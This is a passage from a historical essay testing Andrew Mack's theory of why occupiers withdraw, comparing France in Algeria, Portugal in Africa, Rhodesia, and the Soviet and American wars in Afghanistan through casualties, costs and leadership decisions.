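France also fought harder in Algeria. At the peak it kept more than 400,000 troops there, over twice as many as in Indochina, and about 1.5 million men served during the war. The army moved over two million Algerians into camps and destroyed some 8,000 villages. About 25,000 French soldiers and 6,000 European civilians died. The FLN lost roughly 150,000 fighters, and estimates of all Algerian deaths range from 400,000 to 1.5 million. France's military deaths came to nearly 0.06 per cent of its population of about 45 million, roughly twice the American share in Vietnam.

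In 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers broke up the FLN's network in Algiers, and according to Mack the FLN never regained the military initiative. The paratroopers had tortured suspects for information, and the historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet later estimated that French forces used torture hundreds of thousands of times during the war. Mack thought that torture helped set off opposition in France, but that people turned against the war chiefly because of the burden it placed on them. Most French people had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Viet Cong. He gave no polling evidence for this ranking, and the two causes are hard to separate, since people who resent a war's burden have more reason to listen to accounts of torture.

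Repression also gave the FLN the mass following it had lacked at the start. By the time the French offered to meet some of the nationalists' original demands, the nationalists were asking for more.

For a time, the settlers prevented a French withdrawal. On 13 May 1958 a crowd in Algiers, fearing that Paris would negotiate, seized the main government building, and Massu announced a "committee of public safety". The crisis ended the Fourth Republic, France's post-war system of government, and brought General Charles de Gaulle to power on 1 June. Mack had argued that a long war strengthens its opponents at home until the government can no longer continue fighting. In France the dispute over the war did bring down a government, but the people responsible wanted to keep Algeria.

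Durez (2021), in *De Gaulle et l'Algérie*, argues that pressure inside France in 1958 favoured staying in Algeria. Opponents of the war included much of the left, several newspapers, students, left-wing Christians and some conservatives who thought colonies a waste of money. He judges that the army outweighed all of them. It was a "veto player", a body whose consent a decision requires. In one poll, 55 per cent of the French called the army's role useful.

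The pressure on France to leave Algeria came from abroad. The FLN could not conquer territory, so it tried to keep Algeria in constant tension and to isolate France diplomatically. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a village in Tunisia, in reprisal for an FLN attack on a French plane. The United States then sent mediators, and by the time de Gaulle took office, American leaders thought Algerian independence was inevitable.

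De Gaulle first tried to reduce both kinds of pressure. He obtained a new constitution with a stronger presidency, moved officers who were too close to the settlers, and reassured the army with a large offensive in 1959. He also tried to get the United States to back France in North Africa. When that failed, he announced on 16 September 1959 that Algerians would choose their own future. Durez concludes that de Gaulle was responding to foreign pressure alone.

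"Alone" is probably too strong, because de Gaulle could not have ignored the war's effect on French politics. But if Durez is mostly right, Algeria is a poor example of Mack's rule that dissent at home forces the occupier out, and fits the broader argument about stakes better. Foreign pressure worked because the war was damaging things de Gaulle also wanted, such as good relations with the United States and with France's other African territories. A government fighting for its country's survival would have given those up.

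De Gaulle increasingly described Algeria as a burden. In a broadcast reported in Time's *Old Man, New Course*, he promised an "Algerian Algeria" and said that France would not stay by force among people who rejected it. In April 1961 the PSU, a small anti-war socialist party, noted in its *Communiqué du Bureau National* (1961) that he had accepted its view that France should stop clinging to costly and bloody domination that led nowhere. By then he had begun to put the matter to voters.

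| Date | Who voted | What they approved | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 1961 | France and Algeria | Self-determination for Algeria | 75% |
| 8 April 1962 | France without Algeria | The peace agreement signed at Évian | 91% |
| 1 July 1962 | Algeria | Independence | 99.7% |

All three votes showed how isolated the settlers had become, but they came after de Gaulle had changed course, so they are not evidence that the public pushed him into it. The Europeans of Algeria, who had more to lose than anyone else in France, could not vote in the April 1962 referendum.

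Some settlers had hoped that the army would save them. *De Gaulle in Algeria*, a newspaper report from December 1960, quotes an officer who doubted it. "It is easy to seize the Government buildings", he said, "But what happens the next day?" By then, many settlers who had sworn two years earlier to keep Algeria French admitted that autonomy or even independence would come. In April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers anyway, but their revolt collapsed within five days. According to The Press' *De Gaulle's Greatest Victory* (1961), they had begun to lose support before they gave up. Diehards in the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), founded shortly before the revolt, kept bombing and murdering in Algeria and France to stop the withdrawal. The French army, part of which had rebelled on the settlers' behalf, spent the last months of the war hunting the OAS.

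The revolt failed because the settlers had no army of their own. A million settlers could not hold down nine million Algerians without conscripts from France, whose homes were safe whatever happened in Algiers. About 900,000 Europeans left within months of independence. The Algerians who had fought for France had even more at stake than the settlers and even less influence over the outcome. France disarmed most of them and left them behind, and the FLN and lynch mobs killed many.

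### Portuguese Africa, 1961–1974

Portugal was a dictatorship, under António Salazar until 1968 and then under Marcelo Caetano. It fought independence movements in Angola from 1961 and soon afterwards in Guinea and Mozambique. It kept an average of 107,000 men in the field each year against a total of 40,000 to 60,000 guerrillas. Its forces suffered about 36,750 casualties, including 8,000 to 9,000 dead.

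The war took a large part of Portugal's budget. Ferraz (2021), in *The Financial Costs of the Portuguese Colonial War, 1961-1974*, put the spending most directly tied to it at an average of 22 per cent of state expenditure, or 3.1 per cent of national income. Other estimates, which count more military spending as part of the war, exceed 40 per cent of the budget. Ferraz also found that the economy tended to grow faster when this spending was higher. This makes it hard to argue that the war was bankrupting Portugal, though it does not show that the war made the country richer. Portugal could still have paid to continue the war when it stopped fighting.

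Portugal also held out much longer than France, fighting for thirteen years while France left after seven and a half. Portugal had just under nine million people and lost about 70 soldiers a year for every million inhabitants, close to the French rate of 75. Some of its dead were Africans recruited locally, so the rate for Portugal itself was lower. Either Portugal had more at stake than France, or its government was less sensitive to similar losses.

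Before he knew how the war would end, Mack gave reasons for thinking that Portugal had more at stake. France and Britain could free their colonies and keep their investments and trade, but Portugal was too poor to do the same. Foreign companies increasingly owned the important businesses in its territories, so Portugal would lose its benefits if it gave up political control. The territories also had large oil deposits, and extensive mineral reserves that companies had barely begun to exploit. Even if the war cost more than the colonies earned at the time, Portugal might have had an economic reason to fight for what they could earn later. The settlers also opposed any move towards independence.

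The other possibility is that its losses put less pressure on the dictatorship because it could silence people who complained. Mack granted that silencing critics helped a closed regime, but he expected the argument over the war to continue inside the ruling elite.

He found that argument already under way in Lisbon. Some in the elite still believed in a Portuguese Africa, others wanted closer ties with Brazil, and a younger group of technocrats saw Portugal's future in the European Community. The technocrats understood that Portugal would have to make peace in Africa to join. Portugal also relied on its NATO allies for weapons, and several of them disliked the war. Ordinary people could not demonstrate, but thousands emigrated to richer European countries.

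Soon after Mack finished the article, a group of junior officers called the Armed Forces Movement overthrew the Portuguese government in a nearly bloodless coup on 25 April 1974. Many of its organisers had served in Guinea. General António de Spínola, a former commander there who had decided that the war was unwinnable, became head of state. He wanted to give the colonies more autonomy within a Portuguese nation, but neither the settlers nor the guerrillas would accept this, and the new government soon dropped the plan. By the end of 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

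Mack added a comment on the coup before publication and treated it as support for his argument. The support is fairly strong, because he had written the main text without knowing the outcome. He was right that a regime without elections or protest marches could still lose its political ability to fight. He was less accurate about who would act. He had written about technocrats and elite factions, but the captains who overthrew the government came from the military, the part of the state that bore the burden of the war.

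Their motives were also partly professional. Twelve years of fighting had created a shortage of officers, so in 1973 the government made it easier for conscript officers to join the permanent corps. Career officers resented losing seniority to them.

Comparing one democracy with one dictatorship cannot settle how much the political system matters, and statistical studies have tested the question on many more wars. But the two cases do suggest that the political system affects how a war ends. French voters approved the withdrawal from Algeria in stages, and the state survived. Portugal's government allowed no way to change the policy, so opponents of the war had to remove the government.

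The Portuguese settlers did not keep fighting without Portugal. Mack reported brief talk in Mozambique of declaring independence under white rule, but it "evaporated" as large numbers of whites left for Portugal and South Africa. Many evidently decided that they could survive elsewhere, although Mack had assumed that people whose survival was at stake would resist bitterly.

### Rhodesia, 1965–1980

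Rhodesia was the one place where settlers managed to break away. It was a British colony whose white minority had governed its internal affairs since 1923. Britain would not grant it independence until its government began to transfer power to the black majority, and on 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence without British consent. Britain imposed sanctions, including an oil embargo, but did not send troops. Rhodesia then had a little over 200,000 whites, outnumbered about twenty to one by black Rhodesians.

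Mack predicted that the settlers in such a state would in many ways be "a more formidable enemy" than the far stronger power they had broken away from, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. Their government would have no distant public that could force it to bring the troops home, and would argue only about how to fight. He called the task of bringing down the settler governments in Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel "extremely onerous".

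For several years the war went as he expected. Two nationalist movements sent guerrillas across the border from Zambia, and the police and army caught most of them quickly. *Lessons for Contemporary Counterinsurgencies* (Hoffman, Taw and Arnold, 1991), a study for the US Army that draws on interviews with former Rhodesian officers, calls the whole 1965–69 campaign a failure for the insurgents. The Rhodesians had informers inside both movements and adapted quickly to new tactics. Later in the war a single unit, the Selous Scouts, was credited with 68 per cent of the guerrillas killed or captured in its area of operations.

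ZANLA, the larger of the two guerrilla armies, then began working with Chinese advisers and spent months winning over or frightening villagers before it moved fighters into an area. From December 1971 it operated from a part of Mozambique where local guerrillas had already pushed back the Portuguese. It avoided battles, mined roads and attacked farms, which forced the Rhodesian army to spread out and damaged the exports that paid for the war. The other guerrilla army, ZIPRA, built up a conventional force with Soviet help and planned to invade with tanks, but the Rhodesians learned of the plan and destroyed its bases. ZANLA did better by trying to wear the enemy down than ZIPRA did by preparing to defeat it in battle.

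The Portuguese coup made the Rhodesians' position much worse. Once Mozambique was independent, ZANLA could attack along the whole eastern border. By the late 1970s the government had only about one soldier for each guerrilla, while military writers commonly recommend ten.

#### Men and money

By December 1978 the war was costing a million dollars a day, according to an estimate quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, and yearly defence spending had risen by 610 per cent in six years. They note that a large American university spent more on its administration. But about 250,000 whites were left in the country, so the war cost nearly 1,500 dollars a year for each white resident. Black Rhodesians also paid taxes, though most had far less to tax.

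The shortage of men was worse. Young white men owed nine months of service in 1972 and eighteen by the end of 1976, by which time older men faced repeated call-ups that took them away from their jobs and farms. Black volunteers made up nearly 70 per cent of the armed forces, so in principle the government could have recruited from millions more people. But it wanted white officers and treated the number of white men as the limit on the size of its army. It was fighting to keep power from the black majority, so it could hardly have armed that majority without restriction.

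White Rhodesians could also leave. By one series of estimates, their number rose from 208,000 in 1965 to about 300,000 in 1975, then fell to 242,000 in 1979. In one November late in the war, 2,057 whites left and 223 arrived. At that rate, the country would lose almost 9 per cent of its whites in a year. Each departure meant more call-ups for the men who stayed, which gave them another reason to go.

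Brownell's *Rhodesia's War of Numbers* (2008) argues that population, more than the fighting, brought down the settler state. In his account, the white population had always been small and transient, emigration was already high before independence, and the guerrilla war made an existing weakness fatal. He is convincing on how fragile the state was, but less convincing when he makes defeat in the "war of numbers" directly responsible for the collapse, as though the guerrillas had only added to it. The white population grew for most of the first ten years after independence and shrank when the fighting and the call-ups became heavy. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the guerrillas made life harder and the settlers, unlike most black Rhodesians, had somewhere else to go.

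#### South Africa and the settlement

Rhodesia had broken with Britain but still depended on South Africa, which provided much of the money for the war, sent thousands of soldiers and police, and controlled the railways and ports that Rhodesia needed once sanctions closed other routes. South Africa also had its own interests, and in the mid-1970s it imposed a ceasefire that Hoffman and colleagues think helped ZANLA recover just after the Rhodesians had badly weakened it.

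Study of Internal Conflict's *Rhodesian Bush War 1965–80* (2023), a short American military case study, argues that South Africa played the decisive part. Under international pressure, South Africa finally enforced the sanctions and cut off Rhodesia's fuel, which forced Smith's government into talks in London in 1979. This simplifies the story, because a CIA chronology records that Rhodesia had already agreed in 1976 to majority rule by March 1978. That month, Smith signed an agreement with moderate black leaders, one of whom, Bishop Abel Muzorewa, became prime minister in mid-1979. The guerrillas had no part in the agreement and kept fighting, and other countries would not recognise the new government. South African pressure was clearly important, but Smith's government was already making concessions.

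The Lancaster House talks in London ended with an agreement on 21 December 1979. Britain briefly resumed authority and supervised new elections. Robert Mugabe, ZANLA's political leader, won them and became Zimbabwe's first prime minister in 1980.

The Rhodesian army had never lost the war in the field. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that its tactical successes gave the government time and leverage and prevented the guerrillas from winning outright. That leverage helped white Rhodesians secure a settlement that reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the new house of assembly for them, but they lost control of the country, which they had fought to keep.

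#### How much the survival stake was worth

Mack was right that the Rhodesian settlers would be hard to beat. Fewer than 300,000 of them kept power for fourteen years after breaking away. The fighting was heavy only from the end of 1972, but they then held out for about as long as France had in Algeria. France had 45 million people, and its army in Algeria alone outnumbered Rhodesia's settlers.

He was wrong to assume that fighting for survival removed the limits on what the settlers could do. It removed only the political limit, which had been the one that mattered in France and Portugal. A small state also runs out of men, money and fuel, and losses and expenses that would have been minor for a great power were enormous for Rhodesia. Holding-out time measures only willingness, and Rhodesia could not have kept fighting without South African fuel, however willing it was.

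Settlers in all three wars depended on people who had less at stake than they did. The French conscripts and Portuguese captains could go home. South Africa wanted a friendly government to its north but cared more about its own position. South Vietnam was in a similar situation when Congress cut its aid. A side fighting for survival can therefore lose because its supporter is fighting a limited war.

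For the settlers, "survival" meant keeping their power and way of life, since most could save their lives by moving. By 1985, only about 100,000 whites remained in Zimbabwe. The settlers would probably have fought longer if defeat had meant death or if no other country would have taken them, but they would still have needed fuel to keep fighting.

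## The Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–1989

Portugal could not leave Africa until its dictatorship fell. The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship, with a censored press and no competitive elections, but it withdrew from Afghanistan while the Communist Party was still in power. It had a clearer reason to stay than the United States had in Vietnam, because Afghanistan was its neighbour. Historians can read records of several meetings of the Politburo, the committee of party leaders that ruled the country, and compare what the leaders said in private with what they did.

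### Why the Soviet leaders went in

Afghan communists seized power in a coup in April 1978. Their reforms set off revolts, and their party split into two hostile factions. They kept asking Moscow for combat troops, and Moscow refused up to thirteen times, according to Halliday (1999) in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*.

In late 1979 the Soviet leaders changed their minds. The Afghan government was losing ground to the mujahideen, the Islamic insurgents. Its new leader, Hafizullah Amin, had overthrown and killed Nur Mohammad Taraki, whom Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet general secretary, liked and had met only weeks earlier. Moscow also suspected that Amin would side with the Americans, who had just lost their ally in Iran. The Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from communist archives, describes this fear as genuine. The fear was probably mistaken,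 since Halliday found no convincing evidence that Amin was working with the United States.

Brezhnev made the decision informally with four colleagues: KGB head Yuri Andropov, defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov. The Politburo approved it on 12 December. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan later that month, killed Amin and replaced him with Babrak Karmal, from the rival faction. The Soviets planned to secure the main cities and roads and seal the border with Pakistan, and expected this to take months, or at most a year or two. Karmal told a colleague that the troops would be gone in six months.

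Soviet leaders thought they had a lot at stake. They did not want a hostile government or an American foothold on their border, and they worried that other communist governments would stop trusting them if they let this one fall. In *A Long Goodbye*, Kalinovsky (2009) puts the most weight on the Soviet Union's reputation as leader of the communist world and defender of the Third World. These fears predate the fighting, so they are fair evidence that the Soviet Union had more at stake than the United States had in Vietnam. But no one thought the Soviet Union itself would fall with Kabul, and the force's official name was the "Limited Contingent". Its aim was also coercive, because troops could hold Kabul but could leave behind a friendly government only if enough Afghans came to accept one.

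### What the war cost

The United States estimated that the Soviet Union kept about 115,000 troops in Afghanistan. In May 1988 Moscow published its losses for the first time, reporting 13,310 killed and 35,478 wounded (*13,310 Killed in 8-Year Afghan War, Soviets Say*, Los Angeles Times). Later official totals came to about 15,000 dead. *The Afghanistan war and the breakdown of the Soviet Union* (Reuveny and Prakash, 1999) lists much higher estimates, including 50,000 from an Estonian youth newspaper, but most of the figures it collects are close to the official one.

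The Soviet Union, with a population of roughly 275 million, lost about 6 soldiers a year for every million inhabitants, compared with about 70 for Portugal and 75 for France in Algeria. According to Halliday, peacetime incidents killed over twice as many Soviet soldiers in a typical year as the fighting in Afghanistan did. Reuveny and Prakash cite an estimate that a million Afghans on both sides died and six million became refugees, from a population of about 18 million. The dead made up more than 5 per cent of the population, roughly a thousand times the Soviet share.

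The financial cost is less certain. In February 1987 the CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* put Soviet spending on the war at about 15 billion rubles through 1986, or a little over 2 billion a year. In a letter to party members in May 1988, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1988) put it at 5 billion a year. Even the higher figure was about 1 per cent of Soviet state spending, while Portugal spent 22 per cent of its state budget on its African wars.

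### From doubt to a deadline

Some Soviet leaders had doubts almost at once. Gromyko came to support diplomacy through the United Nations in June 1980. His deputy, Georgi Kornienko, later wrote that by 1981 most of the leaders who could think realistically knew that force would not settle the conflict. Officials who write memoirs after a defeat tend to present themselves favourably, but the indirect talks that began between the Afghan and Pakistani governments in 1982 support his account.

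Brezhnev died that November, and Andropov succeeded him. In March 1983 Andropov gave the UN secretary-general four reasons why the Soviet presence in Afghanistan was against Soviet interests. He took a harder line with his colleagues, according to minutes from early 1983 that the Bukovsky Archive published in 2016 as *Withdrawal from Afghanistan*. Gromyko reported that about a third of the districts were outside the government's control and advised against agreeing to a withdrawal schedule. Andropov said that the Soviets were fighting American imperialism and "that is why we cannot back off". He evidently didn't find a war of more than a decade unusual, since he reminded the others that the Red Army had fought rebels in Soviet Central Asia until the mid-1930s.

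Andropov died in February 1984. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill and died thirteen months later. Under Chernenko the army stepped up its operations, and 1984 was the deadliest year of the war for Soviet troops.

Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and told Karmal within days that Soviet troops could not stay forever. The decision in principle to withdraw came at a Politburo meeting on 17 October 1985, according to *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2009), a document collection from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. At the meeting, Gorbachev read out citizens' letters against the war and said he had told Karmal that the Soviet Union would in future help with arms, not troops. In February 1986 he publicly called the war a "bleeding wound".

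Gorbachev did not yet order the army home, but let it try for better results in 1985 and 1986. In May 1986 Moscow replaced Karmal with Mohammad Najibullah, the head of the Afghan secret police. That summer Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of six regiments, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan* (1986) reported, but the reduction was only a token one.

On 13 November 1986, the Politburo agreed to bring half the Soviet troops home in 1987 and the rest in 1988. According to the *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes*, published by the Wilson Center, Gorbachev warned that the war would last another 20 or 30 years unless they changed their approach. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, said Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of the country, yet rebels held most of it. The Afghan government had nearly 300,000 men in its army, police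 and security service. Akhromeyev said the Soviet army could keep things as they were, but "we have lost the battle for the Afghan people". A diplomat added that the government controlled only 5 million of the 18 million Afghans.

Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev also took notes. In his version, *Politburo Session 13 November 1986* (Chernyaev, 1986), Akhromeyev explained that the insurgents came back and restored everything as soon as Soviet troops left a place. Mack had described the same dilemma, in which an occupier cannot spread out its troops and concentrate them at the same time. No leader in either record argued for staying.

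### Why leaving took two more years

The Soviet leaders wanted to leave without appearing to have lost. The Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 21-22 January 1987* show Yegor Ligachev, one of the party's most senior men, admitting that they had suffered a defeat but rejecting leaving "like the Americans did from Vietnam". At the same meeting, the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, said that nobody could win such a war militarily. A month later, according to the Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987*, Gorbachev mentioned sending another 200,000 troops but rejected the idea, saying it would mean the collapse of their whole cause. He also warned against bringing the Soviet advisers home too fast, because "everyone will see that we're running away".

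Moscow therefore spent 1987 trying to make Najibullah's government strong enough to survive. It pressed him to share power with his opponents under a policy called national reconciliation. Najibullah agreed but then delayed. Kalinovsky argues that Afghan communists had learned to play Soviet agencies off against each other, and Halliday also describes this. The KGB favoured Najibullah, as did the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, whom Western governments regarded as one of the most liberal men in Moscow.

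The Americans were a further obstacle. Soviet leaders had assumed that the United States would stop arming the mujahideen once Soviet troops left. Some officials in Washington preferred to keep the Soviet army in Afghanistan and make it suffer. According to the National Security Archive (2019), President Reagan had spoken in 1985 of all outside forces withdrawing together, but by 1988 his government insisted on continuing to arm the mujahideen.

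Shevardnadze told the Americans in September 1987 that the troops would leave. On 8 February 1988 Gorbachev announced a timetable. He had written in the date himself without clearing it with the rest of the leadership. The United States then refused to cut off arms, but he went ahead. In April Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords, with the two superpowers as guarantors. The accords covered the Soviet withdrawal and forbade interference across the border, but each superpower went on arming its own side. The first units left in May.

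In January 1989 Najibullah begged for help, and Shevardnadze wanted to slow the withdrawal or leave some forces behind. The military leaders objected, and the Politburo settled for helping the Afghans guard the supply road to Kabul (Politburo minutes, Wilson Center, 1989). The last troops crossed the border on 15 February.

### Why the Soviet Union left

The dates help to sort out the explanations. The yearly deaths below come from figures that the party newspaper *Pravda* published in August 1989.

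| Year | Soviet deaths | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2,343 | Chernenko takes office; the army steps up operations |
| 1985 | 1,868 | Gorbachev takes office in March; decision in principle in October |
| 1986 | 1,333 | American Stinger missiles arrive from September; two-year deadline in November |
| 1987 | 1,215 | Shevardnadze tells the Americans that the troops will leave |
| 1988 | 759 | Timetable, Geneva Accords and first withdrawals |
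| 1989 | 53 | Last troops leave in February |

The Politburo decided in principle to leave Afghanistan eleven months before the first Stingers arrived, although many Americans credited these shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles with the withdrawal. It set its deadline about two months after they arrived, but neither record of that meeting mentions missiles. Soviet deaths also kept falling. In March 1988, a senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1988), "Without the Stinger, I doubt the Soviets would be leaving," and claimed that the insurgents were shooting down perhaps one aircraft a day. Mendelson (1993), in *Internal Battles and External Wars*, cites evidence that Soviet combat tactics had already changed in 1986 before the missiles arrived, although helicopter pilots generally flew higher afterwards. She also quotes Abdul Haq, a mujahideen commander who thought people exaggerated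 the missiles' effect.

The wider American effort is harder to dismiss. By the figures Mendelson cites, aid to the insurgents rose from an average of $50 million a year in 1980–84 to $470 million in 1986 and $630 million in 1987. The money helped prevent the military improvement Gorbachev had hoped for. In January 1987 Sokolov reported that the shelling of Soviet garrisons had doubled. The aid, including the missiles, may have made it easier for Gorbachev to insist on leaving in 1988 without the guarantees he wanted. But American policy also gave the Soviet leaders a reason to delay, because they feared a well-supplied enemy would take Kabul as soon as they left.

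Economic strain explains the withdrawal less well. The CIA study found that the war had not been a substantial drain on the Soviet economy, and the National Security Archive summarises it as predicting that rising costs would probably not change Soviet decisions. The Soviets did later withdraw, but the study could still be right that cost was not the reason. In January 1987 Shevardnadze complained of spending a billion rubles a year, then cited American and Japanese guesses of two or three billion, because the premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, did not have the figures. A government that left a war because it could not afford it would presumably know how much it was spending. Ryzhkov himself thought it "better to pay with money and kerosene, not with men".

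That remark fits the argument from stakes. The leaders still valued a friendly Afghanistan enough to send it rubles and weapons, but no longer enough to lose Soviet lives for it. They also would not risk their relations with the West for it. In early 1988 Gorbachev was finishing an agreement with the United States to remove nuclear missiles from Europe, and Halliday thinks he would not sacrifice it for Afghanistan. De Gaulle had weighed Algeria against his other interests in much the same way.

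The small Soviet stake does not explain why the decision to leave came when it did, though. The border with Afghanistan was the same in 1983 as in 1986, and losses were falling by the time the Politburo set its deadline. By the simple formula for holding-out time, an occupier with losses this low should have been able to go on for decades. Akhromeyev said the army could hold its position, and Halliday believes that a more solid Soviet Union "could have sustained it indefinitely". But the leaders had stopped believing that holding on would achieve anything, and the formula does not account for that change.

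Mack's mechanism was present but weak. People wrote letters to the newspapers, and Reuveny and Prakash list scattered demonstrations, including one in Tajikistan in 1982. Mack had expected the quarrel in a closed regime to move into the elite. It did, but by late 1986 the elite was arguing about how to leave. No revolt like the Portuguese captains' threatened the government.

Mendelson attributes the change to a shift in who held power. Before 1985, she argues, a network of specialists in Moscow's research institutes had come to doubt both the war and the wider foreign policy behind it. They could influence policy only when they had access to a leader who cared about their ideas and controlled the agenda. Gorbachev consulted them, and he replaced much of the old leadership. Eight men joined the Politburo in his first year, and 125 of the 307 members of the Central Committee elected in 1986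 were new. Once he had consolidated power, he could do what the specialists recommended. Mendelson interviewed Akhromeyev and several of the advisers.

Halliday objects that leaders pick experts who suit them, and that many experts had endorsed the invasion. He thinks the change came mainly because the leaders realised they could not win. The Politburo records give this some support. Gromyko, the most prominent survivor of the old guard, called in November 1986 for an end to the war, while the supposed reformer Shevardnadze became the main advocate of delay. Kalinovsky also sees more continuity than Mendelson does. In his account, Brezhnev, Andropov and Gorbachev all looked for a way out while trying to stabilise the government in Kabul.

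The specialists Mendelson describes probably mattered less than she suggests, but the change of leader mattered a great deal. Every general secretary wanted to withdraw, but only once Kabul had a stable, friendly government and foreign help for the insurgents had ended. Neither condition was likely to be met, so a leader who kept insisting on them would have stayed. Gorbachev insisted on them for three years and then withdrew without them.

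### Whether the same leaders would have left

Four of the five men who decided to invade, meeting in Brezhnev's office, had died by the end of 1984. Only Gromyko lived to vote on the withdrawal, and he supported it. His vote is some evidence that the people who start a war can change their minds. But Gorbachev had already moved him out of the foreign ministry and made it clear that he wanted to withdraw, so the vote does not show what Gromyko would have done in charge.

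Andropov's intentions are harder to judge. Kornienko believed that Andropov had given up on a military solution and wanted to broaden the Afghan government so that the army could leave. A KGB officer who went with Andropov to Kabul in April 1982 remembered him concluding that they should make an all-out effort to win that year. Mendelson suggests that he may have wanted to end the war to save resources for a possible conflict in Europe. These accounts conflict, and Andropov's remarks to the UN could have been diplomacy. His 1983 statement to the Politburo that they could not back off is the better guide to how he would have acted.

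The old leaders would probably have kept troops in Afghanistan well beyond 1989. They could bear the losses, no election or free press threatened them, and leaving would have meant admitting that they had been wrong. They might still have left eventually, since several of them knew that the military position was not improving. But most of them reportedly had doubts by 1981, and no withdrawal had followed by 1985. Gorbachev, who finally ordered one, had not made the decision to invade. Even he took almost four years to get the troops out, and about a third of the Soviet deaths occurred in that time. The Afghans benefited from the old leaders' age and poor health. People living under a ruler who never died or lost office could not count on a successor less committed to the original decision.

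### Najibullah without Soviet troops

Almost everyone in Washington expected Najibullah's government to fall quickly after the Soviets left, but it lasted more than three years. It repelled mujahideen attacks on provincial towns and survived a coup attempt by its own defence minister in 1990. Najibullah had made local truces with tribal and guerrilla leaders and paid militias to fight for him, and the Soviet withdrawal may have removed one of the insurgents' best arguments.

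He also had a great deal of Soviet help. A Defence Ministry memorandum of March 1990, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Military assistance* (2017), refers to proposals to send him some 1.8 billion rubles' worth of equipment that year. Mendelson cites press reports that put total Soviet aid in 1990 at between $250 million and $400 million a month. If either figure is roughly right, Moscow was still spending heavily on Afghanistan after its troops had left.

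The aid ended because of events in Moscow. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. One of them was Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB and Najibullah's longtime patron. The attempt failed, and in September the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop supplying arms to either side. The Soviet Union dissolved in December. Najibullah's party was already divided, and his government collapsed in April 1992 after Uzbek militias in the north turned against him.

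Like South Vietnam, the Afghan government survived after its ally's troops left but fell after losing its ally's supplies. Katz argues in *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan*, written while American troops were still fighting there, that the government need not have fallen. It seems plausible that it could have lasted another year or two, but a government that depended on hired militias would always have needed someone to pay them. The mujahideen outlasted the Soviet army, which left in 1989, but they took Kabul only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

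### Whether the war helped break the Soviet Union

Reuveny and Prakash argue that the war was a key cause of the Soviet collapse, though not the only one, and that it contributed in four ways. It convinced Soviet leaders that force was a poor way to hold their own country together. It discredited the army, which had seemed invincible. It gave non-Russians a shared grievance, because they saw themselves dying in a Russian war. It also led to critical reporting and left many angry veterans, who began to organise outside the party.

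They have evidence for each. Draft resistance spread in the Baltic republics, Georgia and Central Asia. A few weeks after the last troops left Afghanistan, the Lithuanian national movement declared that its goal was full independence. Shevardnadze said in 1992 that leaving Afghanistan had been the first and hardest decision and that "everything else flowed from that". Kalinovsky notes that when a crisis broke out in Poland in 1980, even Andropov conceded that the Soviet Union had used up its "quota of interventions abroad".

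The argument is strongest on the reluctance to use force and weakest on how much the war added to older problems. Reuveny and Prakash treat 1986 as the turning point and describe mounting casualties, but official yearly deaths had been falling since 1984. The Baltic peoples had wanted independence long before 1979. Soviet leaders still used troops at home after the withdrawal, and those troops killed demonstrators in Tbilisi in April 1989 and more than a hundred people in Baku in January 1990. Halliday thinks the influence ran mostly the other way, and that the weakening of the Soviet system turned a bearable war into a defeat.

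Both could be true, since a weak state finds a war harder to bear and a failing war makes it look weaker. The war probably sped up the collapse, but economic failure, nationalism and Gorbachev's reforms would have threatened the Soviet Union even without it. If an occupier rules other unwilling peoples, a small war can harm it far beyond the loss of soldiers and money, because those peoples are watching to see whether it can still win.

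## The United States in Afghanistan, 2001–2021

The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, about twice as long as the Soviet Union had. It invaded in October 2001, weeks after al-Qaeda killed 2,977 people in the attacks of 11 September. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that then governed most of Afghanistan, had sheltered al-Qaeda and its leader, Osama bin Laden. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power by the end of the year. The Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and began an insurgency against the new government. By 2009 they had gained so much ground that President Barack Obama sent tens of thousands more troops, an escalation known as the surge.

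The last American troops left on 30 August 2021, when the war was costing the United States far less than it had ten years earlier. The figures below are rounded.

| Year | American deaths | American troops near the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 2008 | 155 | 30,000 |
| 2010 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 2012 | 310 | 65,000 |
| 2014 | 55 | 10,000 |
| 2016 | 10 | 8,500 |
| 2019 | 20 | 13,000 |
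| 2020 | 10 | 2,500 (January 2021) |

Spending fell more slowly, from nearly $100 billion a year at the height of the surge to about $45 billion in 2018, which was roughly 1 per cent of the federal budget.

The war killed 2,461 Americans, or about 0.4 a year per million people in the United States. The equivalent home-population rate was 6 for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and about 75 for France in Algeria. At the 2019 rate, the United States would have taken more than 120 years to lose another 2,461 people. If an occupier left once its losses matched what it had at stake, the United States would have left around 2011 or stayed for generations.

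### From Doha to the fall of Kabul

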